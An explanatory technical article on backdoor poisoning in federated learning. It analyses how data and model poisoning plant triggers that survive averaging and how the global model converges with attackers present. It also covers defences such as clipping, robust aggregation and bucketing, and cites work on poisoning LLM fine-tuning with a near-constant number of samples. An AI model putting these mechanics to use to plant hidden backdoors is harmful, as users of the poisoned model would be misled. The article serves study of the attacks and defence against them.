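# Backdoor poisoning in federated learning: does the global model still converge, and at what cost in benign accuracy?

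## How federated training works and what a backdoor attack tries to keep intact

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. The name comes from Google, where *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the examples of phone keyboards that predict the next word and photo apps that predict which pictures a user will look at again. Messages and photos are private, and ordinary use supplies the labels, since the word a person types next is the correct answer to the prediction. A *client* is a device or organisation that trains the model on its own data. A server coordinates the clients and keeps the shared copy, the *global model*.

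The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check that data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) argues that with millions of participants, nobody can make sure that all are honest. An attacker who controls a few clients can plant a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that makes the model misclassify inputs of the attacker's choosing without changing how it handles other inputs. A client is *compromised* if the attacker controls its data or training, and *benign* otherwise. The two questions here are whether the global model still converges when some clients are compromised, and how much the backdoor reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Answering both starts with how the server combines the clients' updates.

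### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the global model, a long list of numbers (its parameters) written $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually with stochastic gradient descent, which shifts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on a handful of examples. The client ends with parameters $w_t^k$ and sends back the *update*, the difference $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server then adds the average of the updates to the global model, with more weight for clients that have more data. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, write this rule, *federated averaging*, as

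$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k},$$

where $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how much of the average the server applies.

Take a model with a single parameter, $w_t = 2.0$, and let $\eta = 1$. Client A has 100 examples and its training moves the parameter to 2.6. Client B has 300 and ends at 1.8; client C has 600 and ends at 2.1. The updates are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, and the server computes

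$$w_{t+1} = 2.0 + \frac{100(0.6) + 300(-0.2) + 600(0.1)}{1000} = 2.06.$$

Client A sent by far the largest update but contributed only 0.06 to the result, because it holds a tenth of the examples. This dilution is the basic obstacle to planting a backdoor through a few clients.

The weights rest on what the clients report about themselves. If A claimed 1,000 examples, the parameter would move to 2.32. Some papers on backdoors therefore weight all clients equally, which removes the reward for lying, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, point out. (Equal weights give 2.17 here, so an honest but small client also gains influence.)

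Now suppose C's training had left the parameter unchanged. The weighted updates would be +60, −60 and 0, so the global model would stay at 2.0 even though A and B both sent non-zero updates. A *stationary point* is a setting of the parameters at which the average update is zero. McMahan and colleagues show that when each client takes one gradient step over all its data, federated averaging is the same as gradient descent on the combined loss, the data-weighted average of the clients' errors. A zero average update then means the combined loss is flat at that point. In practice, clients take many local steps per round, so the match is only approximate.

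### Clients with different data

The data on one person's phone does not represent the population, and some people use their phones much more than others. To simulate such *heterogeneous data*, researchers split a standard dataset unevenly. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's mix of classes at random, $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix and Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions. Every client gets the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

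They tried this on CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and no attacker. Training on pooled data reached 86% accuracy. With five clients per round, federated averaging fell to around 35% on the most skewed data, and its training error swung more from round to round. Some runs with few clients per round had trouble converging within 10,000 rounds. The effect is milder in the range that most security papers use. With ten clients and no attack, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu measured 76.5% on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$ and 72.3% at $\alpha = 0.25$. That four-point difference is still larger than the drop many attacks cause, so it is hard to judge a backdoor's damage without an unattacked run at the same $\alpha$. The papers that Dao and colleagues set out to compare used $\alpha$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

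### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal the data used to compute them. For example, a typical keyboard model has parameters tied to each word in its vocabulary, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed. *Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) made this method workable for phones.

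In the three-client round, the server needs the sum of the weighted updates +60, −60 and +60. Suppose A and B agree on a mask of 17, A and C on 5, and B and C on 40. A sends 60 + 17 + 5 = 82, B sends −60 − 17 + 40 = −37, and C sends 60 − 5 − 40 = 15. These add up to the correct total of 60, but none matches what its sender computed. The real protocol uses wrap-around arithmetic so that each masked number looks uniformly random. It can still recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway. According to *DisAgg* (2026), masking every pair makes the server's workload grow with the square of the number of clients, and a later version that links each client to only a few neighbours reduces this to roughly $N \log N$.

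The protection also covers attackers. If A's update carries a backdoor, the server cannot detect that one of the updates was odd or trace it to A.

### Attacks that need training to work

*Untargeted poisoning* aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, often by keeping training from converging, and some papers call these convergence attacks. In the worst case, called Byzantine, the compromised clients may send any numbers at all. Training can then converge to a poor model or diverge, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that a single round of attack is often enough to ruin an unprotected model. But routine performance metrics usually reveal this kind of poisoning, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

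A backdoor attacker, by contrast, wants the global model to perform well, because operators discard a model that fails its tests, and the backdoor is lost with it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accordingly define the attacker's goal as high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, sustained over many rounds. Such an attacker depends on the benign clients' training going well, so a good accuracy curve is no evidence that the clients are honest. But according to the survey, a backdoor tied to a feature that occurs in every test input is in effect an untargeted attack.

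An attacker can corrupt either a client's training data or the update it sends. *Data poisoning* changes the training examples, for instance by labelling pictures of green cars "bird", but leaves the training procedure unchanged. *Model poisoning* changes the update itself before it goes to the server. In one variant, model replacement, the compromised client enlarges its update so that averaging does not dilute it. Because bad data also produce a bad update, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. It conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, but reports no known formal statement to that effect.

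The *targeted inputs* are those the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Some carry an added *trigger*, such as a small pattern of pixels in one corner, which the attacker must place on the input when using the backdoor. Others share a natural feature, and a backdoor that targets them is often called *semantic*. A model with a semantic backdoor may label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or complete one particular sentence with a brand name, and it will do so on ordinary users' inputs without the attacker altering them.

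In *coordinated poisoning*, several compromised clients work towards one agreed result. They can all train on the same trigger, or each on a fragment of a trigger that the attacker later presents whole. They need not act at the same time, since clients in one round can prepare the model for clients in a later one. Clients are usually selected at random, so the number of compromised clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, with 100 clients, ten of them compromised and ten selected per round, a round includes one compromised client on average, and about a third of the rounds include none. Poisoned updates therefore arrive in bursts, with stretches of purely benign training in between. Dao and colleagues also report that model poisoning depends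 greatly on whether the colluders train on the same data, a detail that most earlier papers ignored.

Most defences act at the averaging step. *Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that gives unusual updates less influence, such as the median, which in the three-client round is +0.1 however large A's update gets. *Norm clipping* shrinks any update longer than a set limit, so a limit of 0.3 reduces A's +0.6 to +0.3. The server can also add a little random noise to the clipped result, which is meant to mask what remains of the backdoor. Each of these defences can reduce accuracy, because A may be an honest client with unusual data. Secure aggregation makes them harder to apply because it hides individual updates from the server, which needs those updates to compute a median and, without them, needs proof that clients clipped. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs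 of that kind as still a research problem.

### Two measures of the outcome

Let $f_w(x)$ be the label that the model with parameters $w$ gives to input $x$. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary test inputs with their correct labels $y$, let $y^*$ be the attacker's chosen label, and let $D_T$ be a set of targeted inputs whose correct label is something other than $y^*$. Then

$$\text{benign accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f_w(x) = y\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_T : f_w(x) = y^*\}|}{|D_T|}.$$

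Many papers call benign accuracy "main-task accuracy". The condition on $D_T$ follows *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026). Without this condition, if the attacker's label is "bird" and a tenth of the triggered test pictures are birds, a clean model scores about 10% by classifying those birds correctly.

Papers measure attack success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their natural-feature backdoors on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three held-out photographs, so their near-perfect success rate covers variations on three pictures of cars. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies a variant in which the clients hold different features of the same records. It averages the success rate over all the original classes, so an attack that works on only a few classes scores badly.

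The misclassifications a backdoor is designed to cause barely affect benign accuracy. Only 30 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.05%, show the green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for their backdoor, and ordinary test inputs contain no pixel triggers. Any real fall in benign accuracy must therefore be a side effect of changing parameters that the main task also uses.

### What "the model converges" can mean

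In mathematical papers, convergence usually refers to the *benign loss*, the model's average error on the benign clients' data. Their theorems show that the slope of this loss becomes small over the training rounds, meaning the model comes close to a stationary point.

Experimenters mostly judge convergence by the test accuracy curve. *FL-PBM* (2026), which proposes a defence, measures convergence by accuracy on clean test inputs, and Dao and colleagues launch their attacks only after the global model has converged in roughly this sense. A level accuracy curve is weaker evidence of convergence than a small slope of the loss, because accuracy depends only on which label the model scores highest. The parameters can drift for many rounds without changing that label for more than a few test inputs.

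Sun and colleagues show that once benign updates have become small, a single undefended round of model replacement can leave the global model close to the attacker's poisoned model. The parameters can also settle at a point where the benign data alone would still move them. In the stationary example, the weighted updates of +60, −60 and 0 keep the global model at 2.0. If A is compromised, the average update of the benign clients, B and C, is −60/900, or about −0.07, so the benign loss still has a slope there. Conversely, the benign loss can be perfectly flat at a model with a working backdoor, because when no benign example contains the trigger, this loss does not depend on how the model treats triggered inputs.

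Finally, the backdoor itself can stop changing, so that the attack success rate levels off. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* averages attack success rate and benign accuracy over the last 100 of 200 rounds to capture this steady state. Steady benign accuracy does not guarantee a steady attack success rate. After a one-round attack on CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoor success jump to almost 100% and later decline, while main-task accuracy did not suffer.

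A result about one of these four quantities need not hold for the others. For example, a theorem that bounds the slope of the benign loss does not limit the attack success rate, and a steady attack success rate does not show that the parameters have stopped moving. Training may also continue after the model converges in any of these senses, because clients may keep updating a federated model for as long as it is in use, and the server may select a compromised client in any new round.

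## What a poisoned average converges to

In the three-client example, training stopped where the benign clients' average update was still −0.07. The distance between such a point and the model the benign clients would have trained alone depends on the attacker's share of the average and on how tightly the benign data constrain the parameters the backdoor uses. Data poisoning is the easiest case to analyse because the whole system then behaves much like ordinary training on a mixture of good and bad examples.

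### The mixed loss

Let $L_B$ be the benign loss and $L_A$ the attacker's loss, meaning the model's average error on the poisoned examples with the labels the attacker gave them. If the poisoned examples carry a share $r$ of the total weight, training minimises

$$L(w) = (1-r)\,L_B(w) + r\,L_A(w).$$

The share $r$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not the fraction of clients that are compromised. If 10 of 100 equally weighted clients are compromised and a fifth of each compromised client's data is poisoned, $r$ is 0.02, because the rest of their data acts as benign data.

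The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. At a stationary point it is zero, so $(1-r)\nabla L_B = -r\nabla L_A$: the benign data and the poisoned data push in exactly opposite directions and cancel. If the attacker's gradient is never longer than $G$, then

$$\|\nabla L_B\| \le \frac{rG}{1-r}.$$

In the three-client example, client A had a tenth of the weight and sent +0.6, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.07, the value found there. With $r = 0.01$ the bound is about $0.0101G$. Convergence theorems often use the squared length, which is about $0.0001G^2$. By either measure the benign loss looks almost converged, and a server could hardly distinguish this from full convergence anyway, since it does not know which clients to leave out of the calculation.

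A similar argument limits the cost in benign loss. Let $w_B$ be the minimum of the benign loss, and suppose training ends at some $w^*$ where the mixed loss is no higher than at $w_B$. Rearranging that inequality gives

$$L_B(w^*) - L_B(w_B) \le \frac{r}{1-r}\,\bigl[L_A(w_B) - L_A(w^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose a clean model gives the attacker's label a probability of one in a thousand on triggered inputs. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the attacker's loss at $w_B$ is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so a 1% share can raise the benign loss by at most 0.07. A small share therefore cannot do large damage to the benign loss if training minimises the mixture properly. However, an increase of 0.07 is not negligible for a model that fits its training data closely, and a given change in loss does not correspond to a fixed change in accuracy.

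The ratio $r/(1-r)$ also appears outside plain averaging. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) studies a form of federated learning in which each user also keeps a local model. When $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm in this setting can guarantee an error factor below $F/(N-F)$, which is the same ratio. The paper also shows that data poisoning can reproduce the effect of a gradient attack if the attacker's gradients converge. At least in this setting, that result counts against the conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning.

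### A one-parameter example

The bound limits the benign slope, but a small slope does not mean that the model is close to the benign minimum. Take a model with one parameter $w$, a benign minimum at 0 and an attacker's minimum at 1:

$$L_B(w) = \tfrac{h}{2}w^2, \qquad L_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

Here $h$ is the *curvature* of the benign loss, the rate at which its slope grows as $w$ moves away from 0. The attacker's curvature is 1. Setting the slope of the mixed loss to zero gives $(1-r)hw + r(w-1) = 0$, so training converges to

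$$w^* = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)h}.$$

For an attacker with a 5% share, the results are:

| Benign curvature $h$ | Limit $w^*$ | Benign slope at the limit | Rise in benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.034 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.0084 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with 5% of the weight moves the model 5% of the way to the attacker's optimum when the two curvatures are equal, and 84% of the way when the benign curvature is a hundredth of the attacker's. With an attacker share of $r$, the model moves halfway when the ratio of benign to attacker curvature is $h = r/(1-r)$, or about 0.053 here, because each side's share multiplied by its curvature is then the same.

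The benign slope gets smaller as the backdoor gets stronger. Near the attacker's minimum, the poisoned examples have little error left, so they contribute little gradient for the benign data to cancel. A nearly flat benign loss is therefore consistent with either no attack or a complete one. In this example, benign loss rises most when the backdoor half succeeds, with a peak increase of 0.0066 at $h \approx 0.053$.

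The value of $w^*$ is not an attack success rate, because a classifier changes its label only when a score crosses a threshold. If the threshold here were $w = 0.5$, the attack would fail completely at $h = 0.1$ and succeed completely at $h = 0.01$.

### When the benign data leave a direction flat

With $h = 0$ the share cancels out of the formula and the limit is 1 for any $r$ above zero. The share then sets only the speed. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ multiplies the remaining distance to the attacker's minimum by $1 - \gamma r$, so a model that starts at 0 has

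$$1 - w_t = (1-\gamma r)^t$$

after $t$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$, covering 90% of the distance takes about 459 steps at $r = 0.05$ and about 2,301 at $r = 0.01$. A run that ends after 500 steps would reach 0.92 with the larger share and only 0.39 with the smaller one, so an attacker with few clients can still fail by running out of time.

Exact flatness is not necessary. Many training recipes include weight decay, a small penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero, which adds some curvature in every direction. At a common setting of 0.0005, the limit for a 5% share is still 0.99.

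Experiments on centralized fine-tuning of language models partly fit this picture. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned share therefore fell from at least 5% to under 0.1% with little effect. The formula predicts this if each run passes over its data the same number of times. A dataset ten times larger then means ten times as many steps at a tenth of the share, so the product $\gamma r t$, which sets the progress, depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The formula is less accurate for the learning rate. It predicts that cutting the rate by a factor of 16 raises the number of samples needed sixteenfold, but the number rose only from 20 to 90.

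### Why large networks have flat directions

If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every benign image, changing a linear classifier's weight on that pixel changes no benign prediction, so the benign loss is exactly flat in that direction. A trigger that brightens the pixel makes the weight affect the prediction. More generally, for a linear model with squared loss, the curvature along a direction equals the average squared size of the data along it, so the benign loss is nearly flat in directions where benign data stay close to zero.

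Large neural networks have many flat directions because they have more parameters than the training data can constrain. A dataset of $N$ examples with $K$ outputs each places at most $NK$ conditions on the parameters. If the network has $P > NK$ parameters, the models that fit the data perfectly form a surface of dimension at least $P - NK$, as *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) notes. For a network with 11 million parameters and ten outputs, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this surface would have at least 10.5 million dimensions.

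Sagun and Evci (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, examined the loss curvatures of trained networks and found that most were near zero, with a few outliers. Adding parameters without changing the data only increased the number near zero, while changing the data affected only the outliers.

A backdoor needs a direction that is flat for the benign data but steep for the triggered inputs, and not all flat directions meet this condition. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that in networks built from ReLU units, symmetry alone produces a number of zero curvatures that grows with the square of the network's width, whatever the data. A ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling all the weights into it and halving the weights out of it, for example, leaves the network's output the same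 on every input, triggered or not. Counting every flat direction therefore overstates how many an attacker can use.

In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved a trained network's weights only along directions that barely changed its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, correcting the small errors as they went. In a small network with 4,611 parameters, the curvature was concentrated in an effective 23 dimensions. In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, they changed the weights by 1.3% and lost less than 1% in accuracy, yet the network's internal representations ended up less similar to the original's than an untrained network's were. The share of flat directions grew with the network's width and shrank as the number of classes rose, which suggests that a large model on an easy task has the most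 room for such changes. Huang and colleagues did not study backdoors, but they warn that matching outputs on one set of inputs does not guarantee matching outputs on others, which for a benign client include triggered images.

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes using a limited amount of clean data to train a path of models between two backdoored ones. Models along the path kept low error on clean inputs while the attack success rate fell. A model could therefore have the same benign performance with or without the backdoor.

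### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a precise definition of the room for a backdoor. They consider a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, in which clean inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the learner picks a classifier from a class $\mathcal{H}$ that contains the true classifier $c^*$. The *memorisation capacity* is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $c$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

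$$c(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[c(x) = c^*(x)\bigr] = 1.$$

In other words, the learner could assign any labels to $k$ extra groups of inputs and still classify clean data correctly with probability 1. For backdoors, the relevant groups are sets of triggered inputs.

Their main theorem says that if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

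$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attempt fails. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way, and it is also an upper limit on the memorisation capacity. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. As the clean dataset grows, the poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero without the attack failing, just as in the flat direction of the one-parameter example.

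Here is an outline of the proof for linear classifiers. Suppose the clean inputs span only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, and the true classifier's score $w^* \cdot x$ stays between $-R$ and $R$ on them. Let $v$ be a unit vector orthogonal to $w^*$ and to every clean input, and let the trigger add $v$ to the input. A classifier with weights $w^* + 2Rv$ gives every clean input its old score, because $v \cdot x = 0$. The trigger raises an input's score by $2R$, to at least $R$, so the label is always +1. There are $d - s$ independent directions of this kind and the attacker can use each one separately, so the capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if the data span 900 of 1,000 dimensions, the attacker can plant at least 100 separate backdoors.

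A companion theorem shows that if the capacity is zero, no attack meets Manoj and Blum's criteria. The capacity is zero, for instance, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin when the clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin, because any such classifier that is right on all the clean data must agree with the true one everywhere. But full coverage by the data is not enough to protect a more flexible class. On the interval from 0 to 1, with clean data everywhere, a classifier that may switch labels more often than the true one needs to can use two extra switches to mislabel a single point. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on clean data, because a single point has probability zero.

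The impossibility theorem's criteria require that the error on clean data can be made as small as one likes, so zero capacity rules out only backdoors that do not reduce benign accuracy. An attacker who accepts some loss of benign accuracy may still succeed, as in the rows of the table where $h$ is above zero. The positive theorem is also limited, because its count of poisoned examples grows with the VC dimension, which is enormous for a modern network. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments of this type do not explain how neural networks generalise.

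### Bounds on clean and backdoor risk

Memorisation capacity settles whether a costless backdoor exists, but gives no figure for the cost when one does not. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound that cost. They start from the same mixture as above: with probability $r$, the attacker shifts a training example by a fixed trigger and gives it the target label. Their measure is *risk*, the average gap between the probability a model predicts and the correct one. Write $R_{\text{mix}}$ for the trained model's risk on the mixture, $R_{\text{clean}}$ for its risk on clean inputs and $R_{\text{trig}}$ for its risk on triggered inputs, where the "correct" answer is the attacker's label. For a long enough trigger,

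$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{1-r} + C\left(\frac{\tau}{1-r}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{r} + C\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how smooth the loss is. Overlap is measured by $\tau$, the probability that a clean input's distance from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger, is more than a quarter of the trigger's length, taking the worse of the two classes.

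The first term in each bound follows from the mixture being a weighted average. If the overlap is negligible and $R_{\text{mix}} = 0.002$, then at $r = 0.01$ the bound on clean risk is 0.00202, almost the same as $R_{\text{mix}}$, while the bound on triggered risk is 0.2. When the poisoned share is small, the bounds therefore guarantee good performance on clean inputs but give only a weak guarantee that the backdoor works.

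Wang and colleagues also prove that if ordinary inputs are fairly common in the region where triggered inputs fall, both risks have positive lower bounds no matter how much data the learner has, because the same input would need two different labels. The theorem covers only triggers that add a fixed pattern, but the reasoning suggests that a semantic backdoor should reduce benign accuracy somewhat, in proportion to how common its targeted inputs are.

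When the clean data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variance, and its squared length must grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. When the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length works. On CIFAR-10, increasing the brightness of a corner patch from 15 to 30 (on a scale of 255) raised backdoor accuracy from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

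Training with a stronger trigger can still make the attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in training but kept it fixed at test time, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a real sign. With 5% of the data poisoned, clean accuracy rose with training strength, but attack success peaked and then declined. Very strong triggers are so easy to classify that the poisoned examples soon stop producing gradient, and the model learns too little in the trigger's direction to react to a weaker version. They proved this for models with convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, and observed the same pattern in a deep network on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also confirmed that attacks work best along low-variance directions.

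The upper bound on triggered risk gets worse as the share shrinks, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a vanishing share. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that with one poisoned example among $n$, the factor $1/r$ equals $n$ and the bound soon becomes useless. They prove that one example can nevertheless be enough for linear models and, under stronger assumptions, for ReLU networks. If clean data leave a direction unused, the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one. Otherwise the clean risk is at most $R_{\text{mix}}/(1 - 1/n)$. The poisoned example may have to be far larger than any clean one, and Peinemann and colleagues do not consider whether anyone would notice it.

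### What carries over to federated training

These theorems all concern central training, where one learner holds all the data. They describe the model that minimises the mixed loss, which does not depend on who stores which example. With full participation and one full gradient step per round, federated averaging is gradient descent on the mixed loss, so the central results apply directly.

A server that weights all clients equally can give a compromised client with little data a large $r$. The model then learns the backdoor faster, but the attacker still needs enough *different* poisoned examples, as Manoj and Blum require, because a model can memorize five examples without treating a sixth the same way. A model-poisoning client also does not have to send the gradient of any loss. If it enlarges its updates tenfold, the bound becomes $10rG/(1-r)$, or about $0.101G$ at a 1% share. Norm clipping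 restores a fixed $G$, which is one reason theorems on robust aggregation limit the influence of single updates.

Real federated training also differs from the quadratic example in that clients often take several local steps per round, which moves the end point. In the example with $h = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, if each client takes $k$ steps of size 0.1 before the server averages the results, the limit falls from 0.345 with one step to 0.264 with ten and 0.077 with a hundred. With enough local steps, each client reaches its own minimum, and the average of those minima is $r$ for any benign curvature $h > 0$. In a direction with $h = 0$, the benign clients never move, so the limit stays at 1 for any number of steps.

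Random client selection makes the share $r$ vary from round to round. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, if the compromised clients poison all their data, $r$ averages 0.1 but is zero in about a third of the rounds. If $h = 1$ and each client takes one step of size 0.1, the parameter keeps fluctuating around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. In a flat direction, rounds without compromised clients leave the parameter unchanged, so they delay the attack but don't undo its earlier progress. In practice, benign training often erodes a backdoor, which suggests that real backdoors rarely lie in perfectly flat directions.

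*BadPromptFL* (2025), on backdoors in federated prompt learning, includes a convergence theorem that allows for several local steps and partial participation. The theorem assumes a bound on how far each malicious client can distort its gradients, which plays the role of $G$. It also requires a step size below $1/(8RL)$, where $R$ is the number of rounds and $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change. Longer runs therefore need smaller steps, so the total distance the model can move under the theorem hardly grows with training time.

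The most serious limitation is that neural network losses are not convex. A quadratic describes such a loss only near a given point, and Huang and colleagues had to recompute the flat directions as the parameters changed because the old ones stopped being flat. The bound $rG/(1-r)$ still holds at every stationary point of the mixed loss, but there can be many such points, some with a working backdoor and some without. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts and when the poisoned updates arrive. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore claims convergence only to a neighbourhood of the benign minima once malicious clients take part, and says these clients may still lead the parameters away from that neighbourhood.

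## Convergence guarantees that assume attackers are present

The bound $rG/(1-r)$ gives no guarantee if a compromised client can send an update of any length, because no finite $G$ then exists and one client can move the average anywhere. Theorems on robust aggregation assume this worst case, in which compromised clients can collude, know what every other client sends, and send any values they like. The theorems then bound the gradient norm of the benign loss at the point where training ends.

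### The robustness coefficient

A robust rule should return something close to the average of the benign updates, although the server does not know which updates are benign. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how well a rule does this. Suppose $m$ of $n$ clients are compromised, with $m < n/2$, and client $i$ sends the vector $g_i$. The server's rule $F$ has *robustness coefficient* $\kappa$ if, for all possible vectors and every set $S$ of $n-m$ clients,

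$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average over $S$. The condition covers every $S$ because any group of $n-m$ clients could be the benign one. The more the benign clients disagree, the larger the error it permits. If they all send the same vector, the rule must return exactly that vector.

A second constant, $\zeta$, limits the disagreement. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of benign clients, $L_i$ the loss of client $i$ and $L_B$ the average of the benign clients' losses. *Bounded heterogeneity* means that at every parameter setting $w$,

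$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_B(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2.$$

At the benign minimum the average gradient is zero, but individual clients still have nonzero gradients, with a typical length of at most $\zeta$.

In the basic theorem, each benign client sends one full gradient per round. The server takes steps of size $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ limits how fast the gradients change, and finally selects the model $\hat w$ at which the aggregate was shortest. After $T$ rounds,

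$$\|\nabla L_B(\hat w)\|^2 \le 4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4\ell\,[L_B(w_0) - \min L_B]}{T}.$$

More rounds shrink the last term but not $4\kappa\zeta^2$, so the benign slope can stay as high as $2\sqrt{\kappa}\,\zeta$ however long training continues.

Allouah and colleagues give $\kappa$ for several common rules, leaving out numerical constants. The *trimmed mean* drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. *Krum* picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. The median treats each parameter separately. With the missing constants set to 1, the limits on the benign slope for 100 clients are:

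| Rule | $\kappa$ | Slope limit, 1 compromised | Slope limit, 10 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{m}{n-2m}\left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)$ | $0.20\,\zeta$ | $0.75\,\zeta$ |
| Krum | $1+\frac{m}{n-2m}$ | $2.01\,\zeta$ | $2.12\,\zeta$ |
| Median | $\left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)^2$ | $2.02\,\zeta$ | $2.25\,\zeta$ |

With ten compromised clients, the trimmed mean guarantees only that the benign slope ends below three quarters of $\zeta$. Cutting the number of attackers from ten to one lowers this limit by a factor of less than four, because the limit depends on the square root of $\kappa$.

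The limits for Krum and the median hardly depend on the number of attackers, because these rules can fail even when there are none. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of clients that alternately hold +1 and −1. The average is close to zero, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1. On an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, models trained with such rules learned only the two or three most common digits, even though every client was honest.

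Their remedy, *bucketing*, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With 100 clients, ten of them compromised, and groups of two, the server has 50 averages to combine. The benign averages vary half as much as the benign updates did, but up to ten of the 50 now contain a compromised client, so the attacker's share can double. With a suitable group size, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared slope, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order of

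$$c\,\delta\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell\Phi}{T}\left(c\,\delta + \frac1n\right)} + \frac{\ell\Phi}{T}.$$

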